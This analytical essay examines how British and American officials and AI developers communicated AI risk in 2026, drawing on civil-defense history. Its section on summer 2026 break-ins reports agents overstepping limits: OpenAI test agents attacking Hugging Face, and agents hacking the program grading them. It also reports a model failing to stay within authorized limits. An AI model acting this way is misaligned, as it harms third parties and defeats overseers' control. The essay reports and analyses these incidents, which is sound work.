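The OpenAI figure shows why de Zoete and Burnikell were worried about partial automation too. Six eight-hour days is 48 hours, so if checking work takes a quarter as long as doing it, one researcher would need 12 hours a day to check what the agents had done. A company in that position will either check less or give the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

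The letter also acknowledges its weaknesses and describes its writers as "highly uncertain". Progress might slow for lack of computing power or new training data, or because AI systems can't interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, which outsiders can't verify. A skeptic could add that an institute set up to study AI risk benefits when ministers worry about it, which is a fair reason to examine the evidence closely.

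One claim in the letter is difficult to test at all. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", in the passage that Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham*. If that's right, the absence of clear evidence today shouldn't comfort anyone much. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a sharp acceleration is coming, and that clear signs would appear in advance only 30 percent of the time. Seeing no signs should then lower the estimate only a little:

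$$P(\text{acceleration} \mid \text{no signs}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 15\%$$

If signs would appear 90 percent of the time, seeing none would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how visible an acceleration would be, and people who distrust the institute may feel that it has issued a warning that nothing can refute. The institute could best answer them by listing in advance the observations that would make it less worried.

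### What had changed since September

The general danger was already known by November. The government had included loss of control in its 2023 analysis, and Kyle had raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves in 2025. Even the 26 percent figure was for August, before Reynolds asked for confidence.

The week before the letter, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline. Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee on November 30 that the attack was "enabled using AI tools". He also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

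Both pieces of evidence about cyberattacks are weaker than they sound. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is more careful, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools and that investigations are continuing. The count of attacks covers public and private organizations, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) points out that Burnham provided no breakdown. Reports can also rise because victims have started looking for AI. If investigators conclude that ordinary criminals attacked the department without AI, critics will use that against the whole warning, although the institute's argument about AI research doesn't depend on the attack.

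The politics had also changed. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July. That may be the main reason the government moved from assurance to admission in ten weeks, since ministers had access to most of the evidence in September.

Some accounts of the institute's warning left out its uncertainty. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to the committee, and said that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't wish to be alarmist. But his office's announcement omits the institute's phrase and quotes him as saying, without qualification, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* also quotes the letter's central warning without the hedge. Unlike in 1961, when the conditions were left out of a reassurance, these accounts left them out of a warning,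 which makes the government more likely to lose credibility if the warning proves to be a false alarm.

Early reaction to the letter, such as Barker (2026), *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, was mostly about what to do next. Burnham's main proposal is an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from "bad actors". He hopes to secure it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though he conceded that the world couldn't wait that long to act. The institute plans to publish draft standards much sooner, but they will be voluntary, so for now Britain has acknowledged a danger without gaining new power over the companies that create it.

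The earlier worked example gives some reason to expect the British public to take the warning seriously. The government had spent September asking for confidence, so it has no obvious wish to frighten people, and a warning from a source known for calm remains persuasive. People who think Burnham is following the headlines have reason to give the warning less weight.

### The Trump administration's denial, and its reasons

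In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and wrote on his social media platform that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He qualified neither statement. Outsiders can't check whether a president is an adequate safeguard, and they can't know until much later whether a forecast of catastrophe was wrong.

One of the Trump administration's two reasons for resisting warnings about AI risk is competition with China. Trump worries that any slowdown in American progress will give Chinese firms an advantage, and he has made winning the AI race a top priority for national and economic security, WSOC-TV (2026) reports. If American companies paused and Chinese companies didn't, a rival government might control the most capable systems, and the United States would have less say over how they were used. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously could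 accept that argument and prefer that the more careful country stay ahead.

This argument is about what to do, though, and doesn't address how large the danger is. The two are easy to confuse when a policy depends on the public accepting a risk. Oakes thought that civil defense officials played down nuclear war to protect such a policy. Eisenhower privately thought the nuclear danger was real, and there is no evidence that Trump privately thinks the same about AI. But people who know that Trump's policy depends on speed have good reason to expect his statements to tend to be reassuring.

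The other reason is doubt about the forecasts, which also has some merit. Nobody has observed an AI system escape human control on a large scale. The British institute calls its own conclusions highly uncertain, and Sunak was right that some experts think loss of control will never happen. Unnecessary regulation would reduce investment and delay medical research. These points support calling the forecasts unproven. Calling them a hoax is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the people giving the warnings know them to be false, even though several of those people run companies that would lose money from a slowdown.

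### A voluntary accord and a small testing center

The administration's actions fit poorly with the word "hoax". Trump had ordered a voluntary review of advanced models in June. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no stated penalties. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

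The accord could be useful because companies can adopt it faster than Congress can pass a law, and an outside auditor who finds a serious problem might shame a company into fixing it. But that would work only if the public learned what the auditor found, and a company that broke its promise would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. Until an auditor publishes a finding unfavorable to a company, the accord looks more like symbolic preparedness than a working safeguard, as does a task force with a name and a leader but no record yet.

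Concern about AI risk is harder to fake in a budget than in a statement. The federal center that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It is strange for the American center to have the smaller budget, since most of the leading developers are American and testing doesn't get cheaper in a bigger country. The figure does leave out other agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and has plainly been studying what AI can do to encryption.

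The British and American governments differ more in their speeches than in their laws. Burnham says nobody has the danger under control and Trump says there isn't much danger, but both governments rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

### Two American answers about encryption

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies responsible for cybersecurity said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, and it protects bank payments, medical records and military orders. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the threat "significant" and urged the operators of the most sensitive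 military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption methods.

IT Pro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that the agencies couldn't agree, but it also quoted Steve Povolny of Exabeam, a security company, who said that they were "answering different questions". Spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them until somebody finds a way to read them. Suppose a record has to stay secret for 20 years and the network carrying it needs 5 years to upgrade. A record sent at the end of those 5 years must stay secret until year 25, so its owner should act now if the encryption could fail within the next 25 years, even if nobody's bank account is in danger this week.

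The joint statement is a fairly good assurance by the standard of the four questions. The agencies had consulted the companies that made the discoveries, they called their view a "current assessment", and the words "immediate" and "widespread" limit the claim. But the statement fails on outside checking. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't identify the affected systems or set a timetable. They had a decent reason for secrecy, since naming a weak method tells attackers where to look. Independent experts still backed the calm part of the message. They told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

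Americans who followed the news in the autumn of 2026 heard from their government that AI danger was a hoax, that it was real but not immediate, and that it was significant. A single sentence might have prevented much of the confusion: "Your payments are safe today, but secrets that must last for decades need better protection now." In 1961, both supporters and skeptics of shelters had complained of the same kind of indecision.

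### Plans for an AI emergency

Governments have more of a plan for some AI emergencies than for others. Clarke distinguishes working plans from symbolic ones by experience, technique and likeness to a familiar disaster, and these criteria give quite different results for a cyberattack and for loss of control over AI.

The National Cyber Security Centre has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. A competent government seems able to do that. Officials have plenty of experience with cyberattacks, and an attack using AI resembles an ordinary one, only faster and with more attempts. Defenders have techniques that work, such as backups and quick software updates. When the Department for Work and Pensions was hit, staff spotted the intrusion and took the affected systems offline, and regular benefits and pensions still went out.

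The British preparations still have gaps. A bill before Parliament would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has promised an amendment that would only commit ministers to review whether the rules should apply to the government's own services, even though the attack that made the subject urgent was on a government department. The Budget added £500 million to test AI, strengthen cyber defenses and protect schools, hospitals and councils, and ministers promised a National Cyber Action Plan for December 9.

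The plan for loss of control is much thinner. There have been only a few incidents, all at developers, and people contained them. The government's own institute has found no reliable evidence that current methods will be good enough. The biggest risk may be that officials plan for loss of control as if it were a cyberattack, because those who write the plan will probably be experts in cyberattacks. Electric utilities made the same kind of mistake with their storm plans. In a cyberattack, an outsider breaks into machines that the defenders own and can switch off. If a developer lost control of its own model, the defenders might be relying on similar models to watch for trouble, and might not know which of their tools to trust.

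Rehearsal would expose some of these problems. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee, an investigation and several reviews, but no exercise. The announcement also didn't explain who would order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, or what would happen if the developer was in California and disagreed. The civil defense agency did practice every summer, though its drills, such as the Ohio hospital's evacuation of pretend patients, show that practice can become a performance. A useful exercise would be mundane. Officials would try to reach the right engineer in the middle of the night and record every unanswered call.

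### What households are told

The most concrete advice to British citizens so far concerns bank accounts. On December 2 Narayan told BBC radio that he had two accounts and that others might consider doing the same "to add a bit of resilience". He also recommended updating software promptly and using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Downing Street later described the bank account suggestion as his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026).

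It's decent advice within limits, much like "duck and cover". Suppose that each bank has a 2 percent chance in any month of an outage long enough to matter. If the outages are unrelated, the chance that two banks both have one in the same month is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004, \text{ or 1 in 2,500}$$

But if half of the risk comes from causes that would hit every bank together, such as an attack on a shared supplier, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 100, so a second account only halves the risk. Accounts with two brands owned by the same group, such as Lloyds and Halifax, may be no safer than one account. The advice therefore works well for an ordinary technical failure, which the BBC thought more likely than a cyberattack, but less well for the large AI-enabled attack that people had in mind. Ruby Flanagan of the consumer group Which? suggested keeping an emergency credit card and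 a little cash, which would still be usable if the card networks failed.

Narayan also said that British banks were "some of the best protected institutions globally", according to LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks*. This assurance compares banks with other institutions but doesn't show whether their protection is enough. The Bank of England had flagged risks from the most advanced AI models a week earlier.

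The day before, when an interviewer asked about an expert who lay awake over the possibility of human extinction, Narayan had said he was "incredibly worried about it". He was talking about different dangers in the two interviews, but a listener who heard both could reasonably have thought the government was recommending a second debit card as protection against extinction. He would have done better to explain the difference and add that a household can do nothing useful about the larger danger. People who believe Burnham's warning may be as fatalistic about precautions with passwords and bank accounts as some Chicagoans were about taking cover in 1959, even though the precautions would protect them from the smaller, much more likely dangers.

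## What AI developers have promised and what followed

Britain and the United States rely on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily, so a great deal depends on what the companies promise and whether they do it. Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also said that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not excuse similar risks from its own.

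Anthropic advertised this pledge. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. As late as May 2025, the company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

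Nine months later, Anthropic's board voted unanimously to drop the pledge, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a report in TIME. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

He argues that if a careful company stops for a year while three careless ones carry on, the world still gets the dangerous models, and the careful company no longer has leading models to study or much influence over the industry. Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that a lone pause might increase it. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

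Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement: its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the federal government had done little about AI safety, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. For the last reason, it cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which described stopping the most capable hackers' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

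These are good reasons not to make such a pledge but weaker reasons to withdraw one. Anthropic could have foreseen most of them in 2023, when it already had competitors that no law restrained.

The company's pledge did include an exception, in a footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how it widened. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many readers took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was making a commitment it could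 not back out of.

Like the shelter slogans of 1961, the publicity left out the condition. The 2023 pledge looks like an honest overestimate of what one company could do. Anthropic's statements after 2024 were closer to false reassurance, because it had widened the exception and still described the policy as a firm commitment.

### What the company still promises

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. That is a bit too strong, because the company kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay developing a very advanced model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match.

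It contains no such promise for cases where several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. A company would lose the most by pausing in that case, which is also when the original pledge would have mattered most.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favorably. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had an incentive not to notice that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Now it can admit that a risk is too high without having to stop, which makes candor easier but also makes the admission less alarming. A pause at a leading AI company would have drawn wide attention, whereas few people will read a long report explaining why the company is going ahead.

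The remaining promises may change too. The version list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions by July 8, whereas the first revision took 13 months. Outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company rewrites every month or so, even though frequent changes are sensible when the technology moves this fast and Anthropic publishes a log of them.

### How a safety framework works

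Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Most follow the same steps, which are easiest to see with biological weapons:

1. The developer describes a danger, such as a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for signs of that ability.
3. If the model has the ability, or might have it, the developer adds safeguards. These can include classifiers, which are programs that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and better security against theft of the model.
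4. Somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer publishes a version of the reasoning.

The fourth step differs most between companies. Samadi (2026) explains in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that an internal advisory group at OpenAI makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind may share some information about serious unresolved risks only with governments. Both companies decide for themselves whether the models they want to sell are safe enough.

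Clarke's criteria of experience, technique and likeness give a mixed result. The measures against known biological weapons do fairly well. Anthropic has some experience, having run its stricter safeguards since May 2025. Its classifiers work at the scale of its business. The task also resembles catching credit card fraud, where the defender expects attackers to keep changing their methods.

The framework does much worse for a model that could do the work of a whole research team. Nobody has had to control such a model. Anthropic's plans include logging all of its important development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. That sounds useful, but the company writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

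Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but the likeness is weak. The strictest biosafety level covers germs that scientists can study today, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". The planners Clarke studied usually hid this sort of ignorance, sometimes from themselves. Anthropic was candid about it in the text, but a label like "AI Safety Level 3" still sounds like an established laboratory standard to anyone who sees only the label.

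### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Many readers think these frameworks claim far too much. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the most detailed case for this view, reviewing five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is deeply pessimistic about superhuman AI, but they speak for themselves and not for the institute.

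AI development has been compared to walking through a minefield. Developers' safety frameworks explain how to avoid the mines they can detect, and a few companies are working on better detectors, but none has a good plan for the mines that nobody can detect. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers didn't yet understand it well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, which is hard to reconcile with that omission.

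Some of their evidence is Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to models that "pose" severe risks when it should refer to models that Google DeepMind *assesses* to pose them. The difference matters because a test can show that a model can do something but not that it can't, since the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have hidden what it can do.

They also noticed an early sign that Anthropic's pledge was weakening. The company had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but by March 2025 it had dropped that promise while keeping the pledge.

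Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. That would help critics, but a number is easy to repeat without its assumptions, as happened with *Life* magazine's shelter estimate. A developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would need a very wide range, and newspapers would probably report only the middle of it.

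Defenders of frameworks can reply that the frameworks have changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy forced it to build better classifiers and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar documents. By late 2026, defenders could also point to delays and to a model OpenAI had decided not to release.

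The argument about safeguards and laws is persuasive, although the claim about what forced Anthropic to act is Anthropic's own. The delays are weaker evidence. When Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, it presented the decision as a voluntary step toward a higher standard. A company may deserve credit for a delay its rules don't require, but such a delay doesn't show that the company would follow its rules when it would rather go ahead. None of this evidence answers the main criticism, because a framework can improve safeguards against known dangers and still encourage too much confidence about other dangers.

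### What a risk rating claims

A developer applying its framework may sum up months of testing in a system card or a longer risk report by calling a risk "low" or "very low". Most people who hear about the document will hear only that rating.

A low risk rating can mean that the overall risk is low, or that a new model adds little to a risk that is already high. Suppose ten companies sell similar models, any one of which could help a terrorist. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly reduce the danger, since the other nine would remain. All ten could report a very low added risk while the total risk was serious. Under the February policy, Anthropic reports on overall risk, and Williams and Freund note that it also assesses the added risk. Readers therefore need to know which risk a rating refers to.

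Outsiders have had a limited role in checking these ratings. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them. The February policy required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had removed so much from the public report that an expert couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's officers and governing bodies would decide whether it had removed that much. Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". In February, Anthropic said none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

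Two other rules partly offset that problem. Most employees can read the unredacted risk reports, and they can report violations anonymously. An employee who knew that a "low" rating was unjustified would have a way to report it, which Eisenhower's civil defense staff did not.

It's also hard to say what would prove a rating wrong. A catastrophe would do it, but the lack of one proves very little. Suppose you think it equally likely that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which deserves the name "very low", or 1 in 20, which doesn't. Five years then pass without a catastrophe:

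$$P(\text{1 in 1,000} \mid \text{5 quiet years}) = \frac{0.999^5}{0.999^5 + 0.95^5} \approx \frac{0.995}{0.995 + 0.774} \approx 56\%$$

Your confidence in the developer's estimate has risen only from 50 to 56 percent, because five quiet years would be nearly as likely if the risk were fifty times higher than the developer said. The developer may still feel that those years have vindicated it.

A "low" risk rating therefore has to be tested against smaller events. A developer could list in advance the findings that would make it withdraw the rating, such as an outsider getting past its safeguards within a certain number of hours, or a model completing a task the company had said the model couldn't do. Critics would then know what to look for, and the developer would find it harder to explain the finding away afterward.

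For biology, the most candid rating may be that nobody can tell. Anthropic said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which seems right. Anthropic also admits, Samadi reports, that ruling out some dangerous capabilities now requires more subjective judgment than it would like. Those admissions are valuable, but they will do little for the public if the headline gives only the rating.

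### The break-ins of summer 2026

A rating is a claim about what a model might do. In July 2026 the public learned what some models had already done.

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found on July 20 that the likely attackers were its own agents, which it had been running in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

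On July 30 Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins its own review had found. They happened during tests it had set up incorrectly, and the Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

OpenAI needed about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and the victim told the public before OpenAI did. Anthropic's earliest case stayed unreported for at least three months, apparently because nobody at the company knew about it. A company that discloses a break-in soon after finding it is being candid, but if finding it took three months, people have good reason to doubt any assurance that the company has its models under control. Because incidents can go undetected, the known ones are a minimum.

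OpenAI did better on outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own reports on August 26, about six weeks after the attack, whereas the EPA's inspector general took nearly two years to report on the air at the World Trade Center. However, the inspector general had a right to the agency's records, while METR could not demand OpenAI's. Anthropic's July account came from its own review.

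Experts disagree about how worried people should be. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that the incidents resulted mostly from poor oversight and engineering, which known security practices can fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused catastrophic damage.

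Both descriptions can be accurate. A better-sealed test environment would have stopped these agents, but they still behaved in a way that nobody intended. The engineering explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, because if the fix was standard practice, the world's leading AI companies were not following it while they tested their models' ability to hack.

Later accounts sometimes made the attack sound milder. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described it as the misbehavior of an agent "deployed in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", so a reader would not guess that one company's agents had broken into the other.

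### When the makers themselves warn

AI developers have come close to advertising that their own products might end civilization. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. The companies that built nuclear bombs never advertised that danger, and civil defense officials didn't build the bombs.

His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is about whether agents will be able to do this, not whether they will, so the absence of such an attack by summer 2027 would not refute it. But many people will think it does and will remember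 his warning as a false alarm.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments would try to bring in China. Anthropic adopted the first step at once, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. In November, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

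Anthropic has also warned investors in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Bloomberg editorial. Few companies have written that about something they sell. But the filing is weaker evidence of what executives believe than it might seem, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. Investors may sue if a company omits a danger, and they rarely complain about extra warnings. Still, having published the warning, Anthropic cannot later claim that it was unaware of these risks.

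OpenAI did more than make statements at the end of September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI acted on its own bad results, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. Civil defense has no real equivalent, because its officials never had a finished product to withhold.

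### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the start moved from November to January and that no incident prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a figure Amodei said was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

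Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. By those figures, six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of the American lead over China, which is a real but limited loss.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, then noted that it had kept releasing models in recent months. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also described a postponed release, but the article explained that the company had delayed pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model. Someone who read only the headlines might later accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it had never made.

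Scripps News also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, which gives people a chance to find problems in the model before it influences its successors. Two weeks may be too short, but this smaller measure may matter more than a single delay because it applies to every new model.

In February, Anthropic argued that a company shouldn't bind itself to pause while its competitors carried on, yet in November it paused. The two can be reconciled, because a six-week pause is easier for a company to sustain than an open-ended one, and choosing to pause is different from making a binding promise to do so. Still, the November decision suggests that Anthropic had more room to act alone than it had claimed, and that it could have replaced its old pledge with a modest one, such as a minimum delay after a serious incident.

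Amodei made one new pledge, in parentheses. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This resembles the 2023 promise, but without the tests and thresholds. It depends only on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising. Calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a "marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. When Amodei published an earlier essay about the risks in January, Quartz said it read like both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

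The timing of the delay is a reason to doubt that it was a sacrifice. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and announced the delay 11 days later. HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the shares rose 8 percent, which was worth roughly $100 billion based on Scripps News's figure of around $1.3 trillion for the company's value. If investors reward a company for slowing down, slowing down is weak evidence of sacrifice. But share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei couldn't have been sure how investors would react. Most executives would expect shareholders to dislike a delay.

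A more serious charge is that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down together, the leading companies keep their lead. Competitors that agree to limit how fast they improve their products are usually called a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal. The Bloomberg editorial says the industry had been asking for exemptions from antitrust law. In China, the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

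All of this would be true even if the danger were real and Amodei were sincere. Fire safety companies profit from fire codes, and fires are still dangerous. Amodei's motive affects how much weight his word should carry, but not the evidence he cites, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

There is also decent evidence that Amodei is sincere. He was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. His proposed legislation would let regulators block a model's training, internal use and release, including at his own company. A firm that only wanted publicity could have proposed less intrusive rules, although a rich company can bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small one.

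Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that it is not always obvious when circumstances have left it no choice. He also objects that a company speeds up the race for everyone when it races to build superhuman AI in order to set a good example.

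The most likely explanation is that Amodei believes his warnings and that they are also good for business. If so, the public can't learn much from actions by Anthropic that serve both safety and profit. It can learn more when the two conflict. They did in the February decision, and the company gave up the promise that might have cost it the most.

People who see AI developers' warnings as advertising will consider the developers unreliable rather than biased toward reassuring the public, and will discount their warnings as well as their reassurances. Civil defense officials seldom faced this suspicion because they had no product to sell.

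Anthropic's delay will provide some better evidence early in 2027. According to HuffPost Greece, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A second delay would be more expensive than the first, especially if OpenAI or a Chinese company released a stronger model in the meantime. If Anthropic starts on time, it could publish what it set out to fix, what it has fixed and what the outside evaluators think of the result.

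## Surveys of trust in those who speak about AI

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Americans had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger some of those leaders had been warning about. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

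Many people must have given both answers. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the overlap would be

$$0.74 + 0.73 - 1 = 0.47$$

So at least 47 percent of Americans distrusted AI executives and also worried about human survival. Distrust of the companies hasn't stopped people from worrying about AI, and it may be one reason they worry, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when people you don't trust control it.

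People can share Anthropic's worry without believing Anthropic. A truck driver in Minnesota cited *The Terminator* when explaining his concern to the Associated Press. He added that he could do nothing to control AI, which sounds much like the Chicagoans who saw no point in taking cover.

### Four answers to nearly the same question

Pollsters asked about human extinction in several ways that autumn and got very different results. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of a survey of 2,545 adults that ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos conducted on October 9–13.

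| Poll | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico/Public First | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

All four results could be accurate, because people can be concerned about something they think has a 2 percent chance of happening if it is bad enough. A newspaper that reported only the first row would make the country look nearly unanimous, and one that reported only the third would make extinction look like a minority worry.

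Wording also explains an apparent disagreement between polls about political parties. The ABC poll found that 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, found 39 percent. The AP-NORC poll let people say they trusted both parties equally, and nearly two in ten did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the ABC poll, the shares choosing the Democrats, the Republicans or neither add up to 94 percent, which leaves little room for such an answer. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't show that people in one poll were more cynical than those in the other.

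### Did the summer's break-ins change opinion?

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time. But a few pollsters have asked the same question more than once, and their results suggest that the break-ins of summer 2026 changed general opinion very little.

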